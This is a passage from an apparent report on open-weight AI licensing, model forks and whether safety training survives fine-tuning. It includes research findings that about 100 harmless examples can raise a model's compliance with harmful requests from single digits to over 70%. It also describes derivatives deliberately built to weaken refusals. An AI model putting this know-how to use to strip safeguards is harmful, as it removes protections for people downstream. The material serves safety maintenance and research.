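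The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up making $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models needs no agreement, while a cloud company with billions in revenue needs one before serving its first K3 customer. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. It may apply to fewer companies in China, where Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. The two accounts are compatible because the big general-purpose clouds exceed the threshold in both countries, while small specialists often don't.

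Alibaba's licence terms changed within a month. The Qwen3.8-Max licence has a $50 million threshold, but the licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen's next architecture, has none. Both licences cover "AI work assistants", products mainly for coding or office work, and the Flash-Next licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Alibaba kept the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. In 2023, Qwen required an application from anyone with over 100 million monthly users. It later moved many models to Apache, and Alibaba has now taken back part of that concession.

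MiniMax set the strictest licence with M2.7, forbidding any commercial use without written permission. Two months later, after users complained, it relaxed the terms for M3. Products that earn less than $20 million a year need only display the model's name and send MiniMax a notice. Users thanked the company on M3's page, though one pointed out that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous and asked whether people could use the model to write software they meant to sell.

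These licences also cover modified versions, which affects anyone who wants to continue the safety work. Suppose a university group fine-tunes M2.7 to resist a new jailbreak. The group may give the result away, but a company would need MiniMax's permission to sell a service based on it, because the licence lists fine-tuned versions among the commercial uses it forbids. A group doing the same with K3 would have more freedom. A large hosting company could not offer the safer version of K3 without a contract with Moonshot, though an existing contract would presumably cover it. HashiCorp's licence turns each version into open source after four years, but the licences for K3, M2.7 and Flash-Next have no such date.

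The terms for Muse Spark Open restrict use as well as hosting. Riley reports that products built on it must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and that the terms prohibit military and critical infrastructure uses. These restrictions make it less open than Glimmer, which Meta released two months earlier.

DeepSeek has sought more revenue without changing its licence. On 13 August it released new V4-Pro weights under the permissive MIT licence and raised the price of its own hosted service. The price of output at peak times rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to Huxiu. The licence lets anyone host V4-Pro and compete with DeepSeek on price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other companies couldn't match its costs, but such a large price rise gives them more room to compete.

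### The commercial reasons

Developers earn very little when other companies host their open models. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, describes Goldman's idea of "paid weights", in which cloud platforms would pay to host models that everyone else could still download for free. The article appeared on 28 July, a day after Moonshot's new terms.

Moonshot has since put the idea into practice. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Moonshot sought up to 30% of what they would earn from K3. The American hosting company DigitalOcean confirmed that it had a paid agreement that included help with deployment and early access to the next model. There is no evidence yet on whether early access extends to corrected models. If it does, customers of paying hosts will get safety fixes before people who run the weights themselves,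 much as vendors can hear about a Valkey flaw before the public does. Huxiu concludes that the licences have mostly led cloud companies to negotiate and haven't yet produced significant revenue.

MiniMax gave a different reason for its M2.7 terms. Ryan Lee, who runs its developer relations, wrote on the model's discussion page that third parties had been hosting poor copies of its models, some too heavily compressed and some "not really our model". He said MiniMax took the blame when users were disappointed. Several users replied that a trademark would work better than a ban on commercial use, because it could stop bad hosts from using the name without restricting good ones. They have a point, but poor copies are also a safety problem. A user who gets a harmful answer from a badly compressed or secretly substituted model has no easy way to know whether the original would have refused.

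Lee also disclosed that people at MiniMax had disagreed over whether to release M2.7 at all, and warned that a backlash would make it harder to argue for the next release. The openness of a model line can depend on one employee winning an internal argument each time, which makes it risky to plan years of maintenance around the line staying open.

Legal risk can narrow a release too. MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model H3. Huxiu reports that the company attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the other exclusions mainly to unsettled regulation.

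Meta's commercial motives are harder to separate from its other motives. It began charging for Muse Spark three months after closing it, which fits a plan to sell access. Meta later returned to open weights, and Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to set itself apart from companies that keep their best models closed.

### Closing as a safety measure

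Meta also gave a safety reason. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Bloomberg after the April launch that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk, the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. According to the summary in Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Meta kept the model proprietary because it couldn't safely contain those risks in an open release. Wang added that other labs were running into the same problem as their models grew.

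There is a good case for withholding weights. If a model can give serious help with a pathogen, a company that hosts it can notice a user who keeps returning to the subject and correct the model the same week. It can do neither once the weights are on someone else's computer, and whoever has them can try to train the refusals away. Testing before release will also miss things, and if someone later discovers a dangerous use, the company can't make anyone with the weights adopt a fix. Of the two choices, only publishing is irreversible, so on this view a developer that is unsure should wait, even if the chance of disaster is small.

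Six months after the April launch, though, Meta published the weights of a later version of the same model. In its October announcement, Meta said that extra safety training had produced strong safeguards and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. The delay may have worked as intended, giving Meta time to make the model safer, or the risk may never have been the main obstacle. Wang was describing early training, and Meta may have dealt with the biological risk before version 1.2, but it did not explain in the announcement what had happened to that risk.

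More safety training makes a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it may leave dangerous knowledge in its weights. If Muse Spark had learned enough biology to be dangerous, training it to refuse would be a weak remedy for an open release, since someone else could extract that knowledge. Meta would then need another reason to consider the release acceptable, such as having removed the knowledge or having concluded that people could get the same help elsewhere.

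The availability of other models also limits how much one company can achieve by closing its own. Llama 3 and Llama 4 were still on thousands of computers when Meta closed Muse Spark, and Meta cannot recall them. By October, Kimi K3 was downloadable too and scored 85 on a coding test on which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, according to Riley. Coding scores are a poor guide to biological risk, so this comparison doesn't prove that Meta's caution was pointless. Keeping a model closed does the most good when it is well ahead of every open model in the dangerous ability itself, and less as open models catch up.

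In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg worried more about a few labs controlling very capable systems than about many people having them. That is a reasonable worry about power, but it doesn't address the narrower worry about pathogens, where a single user can be enough to cause serious harm. Meta's own practice is mixed, since it kept Muse Wonder proprietary a few weeks later.

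Closing the newest model can make that model safer, but it doesn't improve the safety of the open models already in use. Those may become less safe if the people who used to test and correct them now work only on the closed model.

### Did anyone fork Llama?

llama.cpp, which some press accounts name as the community's continuation of Llama, is a program for running models on ordinary computers. It started with Llama, hence the name, but it contains no model, and work on it doesn't correct anything in Llama's weights. Meta lists it among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open, which isn't a Llama model.

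Llama has many derivatives, and some of their makers may still be improving them, but no team has become known for maintaining Llama 4 the way OpenTofu's team did for Terraform within weeks. A small team could be maintaining it without attracting much attention, but a project with Valkey's backing would be hard to miss.

There was also little reason to start one. When Artificial Analysis tested Glimmer in August 2026, it gave Llama 4 Maverick 14 points on its index, against 38 for Qwen3.6 27B and 36 for Kimi K2.5. A team could have spent heavily on computing to improve Llama and still ended up well behind models that anyone could download for free. Terraform's users, by contrast, had no free alternative that was so much better than what they already used.

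Changing models is also easier than changing databases. A company that leaves Redis has to move its data and check every program that relies on Redis's behaviour. Most programs that serve open models accept requests in the same format, so a developer can often switch an application to a new model by changing a few settings. The developer can try the new model in an afternoon, though getting it to behave well takes longer.

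### Where the users went

Usage figures are consistent with people having switched from Llama to Qwen, but don't prove it. According to eWeek, Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives, and calls Qwen the world's most-downloaded open model family. These are the company's own cumulative totals, which include automated downloads and downloads by people who never used Llama. They also don't show when anyone switched.

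Downloads are also very uneven across models. The page for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 recorded only 3,832 in a month, so nearly all of Qwen's total must come from other, mostly smaller models. Few people have the hardware for a model that size. The new licence terms mainly affect these very large models and the companies that host them for others.

Scattered signs suggest that American companies are building on Chinese weights. In the M2.7 forum discussion, one user says that Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5 through an American hosting company that had its own deal with Moonshot. This is only an anecdote. A proper test of whether developers switched from Llama to Chinese models would track the number of new Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek derivatives each month from before Llama 4 to after Muse Spark, and preferably ask people who stopped using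 Llama why they did.

Meta's closure may not have caused Llama's decline. Llama 4 had disappointed people a year before Muse Spark appeared, and Qwen was already popular. Many users probably left because better models were available, and would have left even if Meta had never closed anything. Llama's decline also has no clear date, whereas the Redis contributors in Foster's data stopped contributing within months of a licence change.

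### What switching leaves behind

Switching solves the user's problem, but some of the safety work doesn't carry over to the new model. Suppose a hospital has spent a year on a Llama 4 assistant. It has a list of prompts that made the model give dangerous advice, a fine-tuned version that handles them better and a filter adjusted to catch what still gets through. When the hospital moves to Qwen, it can and should rerun the prompts, but the old results are no evidence about the new model. Qwen may handle those prompts safely and fail on others that nobody thought to try on Llama.

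The fine-tuned version is harder to carry over to another model because its improvements are changes to Llama's weights, which nobody can copy into a model with a different structure. If the hospital kept its training examples, it can use them to train Qwen and test the result. If it got the safer version from someone who published only the weights, it has to start again.

Filters and guard models carry over better because they are separate programs. Meta's developer site still groups its safety tools under the name "Llama Protections" and has a "Llama Defenders Program", although its newest models are no longer Llamas. The tools may work well with Muse or Qwen, but a guard model can miss harmful answers in a style it hasn't seen before and can block harmless ones, so the hospital has to measure both kinds of error again.

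A team that left Llama for Qwen because Qwen was open now has to read a new licence for each large release. If it decides to switch again, it may have to repeat the same work.

Some users won't be able to switch because they have built Llama into products that are expensive to change, and others won't know that the derivative they use came from Llama. As more active users leave, fewer people will remain to notice when a new jailbreak works on the old model. Valkey's users have a team to report flaws to. Llama 4 users can report a jailbreak to Meta, but Meta now puts its new work into Muse.

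## What a fork of a model inherits and what it must rebuild

A team that wanted to take over Llama 4 could download its weights, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into the fragments a model reads), a licence and a model card. OpenTofu's developers started with more. They had Terraform's source code, the scripts that turn it into a working program, the automated tests HashiCorp's engineers had written, and a history of every change. The discussions of past bugs stayed on HashiCorp's page, but anyone could read them.

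| What maintainers need | Software fork | Typical model fork | What they can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy | Source code | Weights and tokenizer | Run it at all |
| Terms and description | Licence and manual | Licence and model card | Know what they may do with it |
| Raw material | Source code and build scripts | No training data, little training code | Trace a fault to its cause |
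| Examples of correct behaviour | Tests | No safety examples | Repeat safety training after a change |
| A way to score new work | Tests | No reward models | Continue training towards the same standard |
| Known failures | Public issue history | No red-team findings | Retest old failures |
| Past emergencies | Public security advisories | No incident records | Learn which failures reached users |
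| Earlier versions | Every past change | Few or none | Go back to a version without the fault |

A software fork doesn't inherit everything either. Private security reports stay with the company, so Valkey's maintainers needed somebody to warn them about the Lua flaw. Model developers also vary in what they publish, though the gaps in the table are normal. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model, notes that most developers don't disclose the data or objectives behind their models' alignment, so users can observe a model's behavior without knowing what its developer intended.

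### What the gaps prevent

Safety training consists largely of showing a model many thousands of requests with suitable answers. Suppose a fork's maintainers train the model on more medical material and its refusals get weaker. They can't repeat the original safety training to fix this, because they don't have the examples. They can write or borrow others, but the model will then refuse a slightly different set of requests. The original developers may have trained it to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous but to refuse to tell anyone how to make the drug, and new examples could easily change either behavior.

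A reward model is a second model that scores answers. Some developers train one and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. The scores reflect many small judgements about what makes a good answer. Maintainers without the reward model can use another model to score answers, but they will then be training towards that model's standards.

Red-team findings matter most after a repair. When programmers fix a bug, they usually add a test to catch it if it returns. The equivalent for a model is the list of prompts that once got past its refusals. Public benchmarks only partly replace that list, because upstream may have trained the model to do well on them and they won't contain the odd failures that testers found by hand. Upstream has a good reason not to publish the list, since the prompts may still work as attacks on older copies, but it could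 share the list privately with a fork's maintainers.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and that outside testers then found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A fork's maintainers who found the same fault might have no previous version to go back to, because developers often publish only the finished weights.

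The missing training data has the most lasting effect. Some safety work happens before training, when the developer removes dangerous material from the text the model will learn from. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons and related subjects, though another study found that it did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but a fork's maintainers would need the original text to filter, and would then have to train the model again from the beginning. Knowledge is hard to remove later, so in practice they have to accept whatever the original developer let the model learn.

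According to Casper and colleagues, model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out. Someone who takes over a model that refuses questions about pathogens may therefore be unable to tell from the card whether the model lacks the knowledge or was only trained to withhold it. In the second case, the model needs much more careful maintenance.

### Mozilla's count

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen "notable open releases" Mozilla analyzed in August 2026 came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Mozilla gives no selection rule for the count beyond "notable", so the result describes some well-known models, not open models in general. Also in the report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. Either that model was not among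 the sixteen or Mozilla thought its data recipe fell short.

The count also needs a small correction, because the ten conditions Mozilla prints beside it come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data. The Initiative's separate definition for AI requires a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, and say where to get each.

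The definition does not require developers to share the data, so a release can fail Mozilla's test even if nobody has asked for the data itself. The definition covers the code for testing a model but not the test results, and it does not mention red-team findings or incident records. A fork of a fully compliant model could therefore lack two of the items in the table.

The European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open each model is, has separate categories for the data used to train the base model and the data used to train the version people use. Safety examples normally belong to the second category, so a developer could publish trillions of words of web text and still keep every safety example private.

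### Olmo, Tülu and Apertus

A few developers publish nearly everything, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that makes the Olmo line of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what Ai2 released: the training data for every stage, the data preparation and training code, the evaluation code, intermediate versions of the model and the training logs.

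Ai2 trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three rounds after pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns from general text). In the first round, the model learned to imitate good answers. In the second, it learned to prefer the better of two answers, and the third was reinforcement learning. The safety prompts are in the first two rounds and come from three public datasets.

| Safety dataset | Prompts for imitation (32-billion-parameter model) | Prompts for comparing pairs |
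|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 9,549 | 927 |
| WildGuardMix | 36,673 | 5,338 |
| WildJailbreak | 40,002 | 5,616 |
| Total | 86,224 | 11,881 |
| Share of all prompts in the round | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Ai2 had already used these safety prompts in Tülu 3, its earlier open recipe for post-training. *WildGuard* (2024) describes WildGuardMix, a dataset built for a guard model. The training set contains 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 with responses. Some requests are direct and others disguised. Many are harmless, which matters because a model that sees only dangerous requests can learn to refuse too much.

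The paper also identifies the models that wrote the answers. For imitation training, Ai2 had DeepSeek R1 answer the safety prompts. For the preference pairs, Ai2 took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far smaller model. Olmo's refusals therefore come partly from two Chinese model lines, and anyone who takes over Olmo can find this in the paper.

They can also question Ai2's general assumption that the larger model's answer was better. That assumption is sensible for mathematics but less obviously right for safety, where the small model's blunt refusal may sometimes be the better answer. Anyone with the dataset can check by reading a few hundred pairs, but Llama's users can't make a comparable check.

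The third round covered mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat, with no separate safety category, but the smaller Olmo 3 Think model's safety score still rose from 65.8 after the first round to 67.7 after the second and 70.7 after the third. A maintainer who repeated only the rounds with safety prompts might therefore get a slightly less safe model than Ai2 did. Ai2's list of released material has no red-team reports or incident log, so even Olmo's successors would have to start their own.

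The Swiss Apertus line includes an item missing from Olmo's list, the charter that the model's alignment follows. Its developers also published the weights, the data recipe, and the training and evaluation code. *Apertus 1.5* names every dataset, its licence and the filtering applied to it, and all the data is publicly available. If Apertus refuses a harmless question, a maintainer can check whether the charter calls for that refusal, whereas with most models they have to guess whether it is a mistake or a policy.

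Somebody who follows a data recipe in five years may still end up with a slightly different collection, because web pages disappear and dataset owners change their terms. Anyone planning to maintain such a model should copy the safety examples while they are available. They would fit on a cheap portable drive. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the data that Ai2 used after pretraining at about 180 gigabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes for the main stage of pretraining.

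### What it costs to repeat safety training

Suppose Ai2 stopped work on Olmo and another team wanted to repeat the later training of the 32-billion-parameter Think model with some new safety examples. Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost. Training and evaluating the original took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. The table shows the rest of the calculation, based on their figures.

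| Work | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 47 days | 1,155,000 | $2.31 million |
| All later training, 9 days | 221,000 | $442,000 |
| Imitation, four trial runs | 36,900 | $74,000 |
| Imitation, one run | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| Comparing pairs, one run | At most 1,150 | At most $2,300 |

The first two rows include the cost of the whole cluster for every day, as Ai2's own total does, although pretraining used only half the cluster for the first nine and a half days. On that basis, everything after pretraining cost about a fifth as much as pretraining. Much of that money went to trial runs to find good settings. A successor could skip some of these runs because Ai2 published the settings it chose, and reinforcement learning would then be the largest item. It took Ai2 five days, so it cost at most about $246,000.

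The new team might not need to repeat all three rounds. The 86,224 safety prompts make up 3.8% of the imitation set, so training on them alone would take roughly 350 chip-hours and cost about $700, if their answers are of average length. But a model trained only on safety examples may start refusing too much or get worse at other tasks. Ai2 mixed its safety examples with mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. A careful team would also mix in other material and test the result, which would raise the cost to perhaps a few thousand dollars.

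Safety training for small models can take very little computing. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three training methods on models including Qwen-3-8B, with each method given half an hour on a single chip. The paper's own method had the lowest rate of successful attacks across ten languages. The half-hour doesn't include producing the example answers, which the researchers had originally paid to generate with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

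Generating the answers used as training data can take more chip-hours than the training itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that making synthetic training data for the Olmo 3 models took about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer. That is more than three times the chip-hours in the whole 56-day training run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Frontier's chips are older and slower and most of the work had nothing to do with safety. But a team that inherits the finished answers avoids nearly all of that computation, while a team with only the weights has to generate answers again or find some elsewhere.

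Staff costs are harder to estimate. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, including 30 core contributors, but they built everything from the web-page filters to the reinforcement-learning software. The nine-day figure also excludes the time Ai2 spent developing the recipe on smaller models. A reasonable guess for a new team is four people for three months, including someone who has run large training jobs and someone who can decide what the model should refuse. At $250,000 a year each with overheads, they would cost about $250,000 in total, roughly as much as the computing, and the team would have to pay it again for each major update.

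Larger models cost more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion parameters. The guide also covers SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages that is much closer to a fork. Its makers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on another 200 billion tokens and then on nearly 17 million example exchanges. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $150,000 at Ai2's price. A university consortium or a medium-sized company could afford that, so money alone doesn't explain why nobody has become known for maintaining Llama 4.

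A team that took over Llama 4 could also use Ai2's safety examples, because they are public. Training on them wouldn't repeat Meta's safety training, and the model would probably refuse somewhat different things, but that would be good enough for many users.

### Are weights like a compiled program?

Companies often sell software only as a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Programmers need the source code to change the software. Critics of open weights say that a model without its training data is much like a compiled program. In *The Model You Cannot Fork*, Voss compares such a model to a loaf without the recipe and argues that a team can run it and adjust it "at the edges" but can't rebuild it.

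Training data is comparable to source code for tracing faults. A programmer can follow a wrong result back to the line of code that caused it, and someone with Olmo's data can search it for the text behind a false claim. Ai2 says that people can trace the model's reasoning back to its training data in this way. People who have only the weights can't do this because they have no training data to search.

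The comparison between model weights and a compiled program works much less well for making changes. Altering a compiled program without its source is slow, specialised work, and nobody does it by giving the program examples of correct behaviour. Training on examples is the normal way to change a model, even for the upstream developer's own engineers. Developers of the Terraform and Redis forks had no equivalent of the half-hour safety training of Qwen-3-8B and had to understand the code before they could fix it.

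Voss also goes too far in saying that weights "cannot be read at all". Researchers can measure what happens inside a model as it answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for six base models from four developers and compares each with the version its developer trained further. It concludes that the further training changes how a model reads out information it already represents internally. If so, a model can hold the right information and still give the wrong answer, and a maintainer would want to know that before trying to teach it the same fact again. The researchers needed only published weights to compare the base and final models. To follow the change step by step, they used Olmo and Apertus, whose developers had also released the intermediate versions.

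Apertus 1.5's developers published the 8-billion-parameter model as it was after each training stage. A fork's maintainers who disagreed with the final alignment stage could start from the version just before it and train their own replacement, without first undoing upstream's work. That earlier version may already have some safety behaviour, so they would have to test it too.

In another respect, training data is less useful than the comparison with source code suggests. Programmers can compile source code in minutes and get more or less the same program. A team with all of Olmo's data would still have to spend over $2 million to rebuild the model, and small differences in the process could make the new model behave a little differently. Nor can anyone read nearly six trillion tokens to find out how the model will behave. Voss concedes that users still have to do the work of understanding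 even the most open model.

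## Whether safety training survives in derivatives and community continuations

Most people who modify a model want it to write better code or work with their company's software, and they assume it will keep refusing whatever it refused before. In laboratory tests, that assumption often fails, sometimes after training on only a hundred harmless examples. A recent audit of public derivatives found smaller losses on average, but it was small and its measurements were noisy. Lost refusals are easy to restore once someone notices they are gone.

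### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the training examples more likely. Ordinary training sets contain hardly any refusals, so they do little to reinforce refusing. The model uses the same weights to explain a tax form and to decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, so each adjustment can affect both.

Very little additional training can damage a model's safety behavior. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of requests the model complied with in a benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, did similar damage to both models.

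The researchers also made two versions of each model with extra safety training, and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version of Llama complied with.

| Llama-3.1-8B version | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
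|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |

LoRA protected the refusals well at first and much less well after 5,000 examples. The middle row should worry anyone who repairs a model with a few hundred safety examples, because that version had a perfect score before the harmless training and did worse than the released model in every column afterwards. A perfect score clearly doesn't mean that the refusals will last, though the figures average only two training runs and the pattern was less consistent for Qwen.

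The settings for full fine-tuning were fairly harsh. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples. A developer who saw that drop would probably retrain the model with gentler settings.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the damage inside the model. They decoded the internal state that each layer updates as the model processes a request, to see whether a word that starts a refusal or one that starts an answer scored higher. In the safe version, the refusal signal became the stronger one in the late layers. After the harmless training, the refusal signal still grew, but the answer signal grew earlier and remained stronger. The model apparently still detected that a request was harmful but answered it anyway.

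Refusals were also unusually sensitive to small changes near the end of the network. In one part of the last layer, the researchers' measure of that sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after the 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for answering science questions. This fits with the model losing its refusals faster than its knowledge.

In one of their experiments, copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that state determines the next word almost by itself, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. The best evidence that the knowledge survives is that a few safety examples bring refusals back. Ten reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training.

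### Drift without conflict

Some earlier researchers attributed the loss of safety after fine-tuning to a few unusual training examples that change the weights in ways that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, according to one ranking. The model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, which is lower than the 76.2% after training on random examples but still far too high.

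*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions in which ordinary training and safety training push the weights, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The result was 0.02 with entirely harmless data, so the two were almost unrelated, and −0.16 with entirely harmful data.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B step by step as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, and compared their movement with that of a safer copy and an unsafe copy they had made. The weights drifted steadily in the unsafe copy's direction and hardly moved in the safer copy's. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if the drift reflects a general habit of answering. The unsafe copy had been trained to answer harmful requests and the Dolly-trained model to answer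 harmless ones, so both could have moved the same way without anything pushing directly against refusal.

In that experiment, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were drifting fastest, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. A developer who tests refusals only early in training could therefore miss most of the decline.

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to requests that appear nowhere in the training data, and the developer can't tell which refusals have been lost by comparing the old and new weights. Software rarely breaks this way. A programmer who adds a command to Valkey can see which lines have changed, and is unlikely to disable the login check in another file without touching it.

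### Whether the original safety examples matter

Refusals may last longer if the safety examples differ from what the model learns later. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They made their own safe model so that they would know exactly which safety examples it had seen. They started with the pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts, paired with answers from Llama 2's official chat version.

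They measured how similarly a model represented each safety example and the later training data, then built versions with the most similar, the least similar or a random set of safety examples. They fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, either alone or with a few safety examples mixed in. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Original safety examples | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with safety examples mixed in |
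|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 31.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 27.7 |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 17.3 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 21.7 |

Similarity made a difference of 5 percentage points after Alpaca alone and about 10 with the added safety examples. That difference is useful, but even the best version became several times more harmful than it had been. The results with only 1,000 original safety examples were less consistent, since the random set did worse than the most similar one.

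People who build on Llama or Qwen can't use this finding directly, because they can't choose the upstream safety examples and can't measure the similarity without a copy of them. They can add safety examples of their own, which made more difference than similarity did. In the Alpaca experiment, adding safety examples equal to about 3% of the data cut harmful answers by 11 to 24 points.

Yi and colleagues propose a more elaborate defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Their method needs 100 safety examples and a copy of the original safety-trained model. At each training step, it compares the customer's update with one that would preserve the original model's behaviour, and removes any part that works against safety. When 5% to 25% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers 4.0% of the time on average, compared with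 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and did almost as well on the customer's task. With harmless data there is little conflict to remove, so most of the protection would presumably come from the safety examples and the original model.

Almost anyone who fine-tunes a model has the resources to use these defences, but laboratory experiments can't show whether people do, or what has happened to the models they publish.

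### An audit of public derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They started with the four most frequently fine-tuned text models of 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024, which had 2,688 derivatives between them. A keyword search of the model pages for terms about training and safety narrowed these to 1,298. A language model then checked what each page documented, and the researchers picked a varied selection by hand from the better-documented ones.

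The researchers kept two families for the main study, comparing eight models with the aligned version of Llama-3.2-1B and four with Qwen3-1.7B. These included models for coding, operating other software and security work, and some whose makers had set out to weaken refusals. The researchers also tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. The study is a reasonable way to find out what can happen to a derivative, but it can't reliably estimate what usually happens, because the sample is tiny and was chosen for variety and documentation.

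Every model answered prompts from the same 15 public benchmarks, 12,538 prompts in all. The researchers used about 60% of the prompts to develop a repair and computed the scores on the rest.

| What the score measures | Benchmarks | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | HarmBench, AdvBench, TrustLLM misuse, TrustLLM jailbreak, CyberSecEval prompt injection | 100 × (1 − share of attacks that succeed) |
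| Cyber misuse | CySecBench, RedCode, and CyberSecEval's code interpreter, MITRE ATT&CK and vulnerability exploitation tests | 100 × (1 − share of attacks that succeed) |
| Harmless requests | FalseReject, CyberSecEval false refusals, XSTest exaggerated safety | 100 × (1 − share of harmless requests refused) |
| General ability | MMLU, BIG-bench Hard | 100 × share of correct answers |

Each of the four scores is an unweighted average of its benchmarks, and the overall score is an unweighted average of the four. The 200 prompts from XSTest therefore count as much as FalseReject's 1,187. The loss is the aligned model's score minus the derivative's, so a negative number in the next table means the derivative did better.

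| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with aligned Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| CyberXP Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 | −3.7 |
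| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| APIGen-FC | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| Mean | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| **Compared with aligned Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| hh_harmful | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| DynaGuard | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
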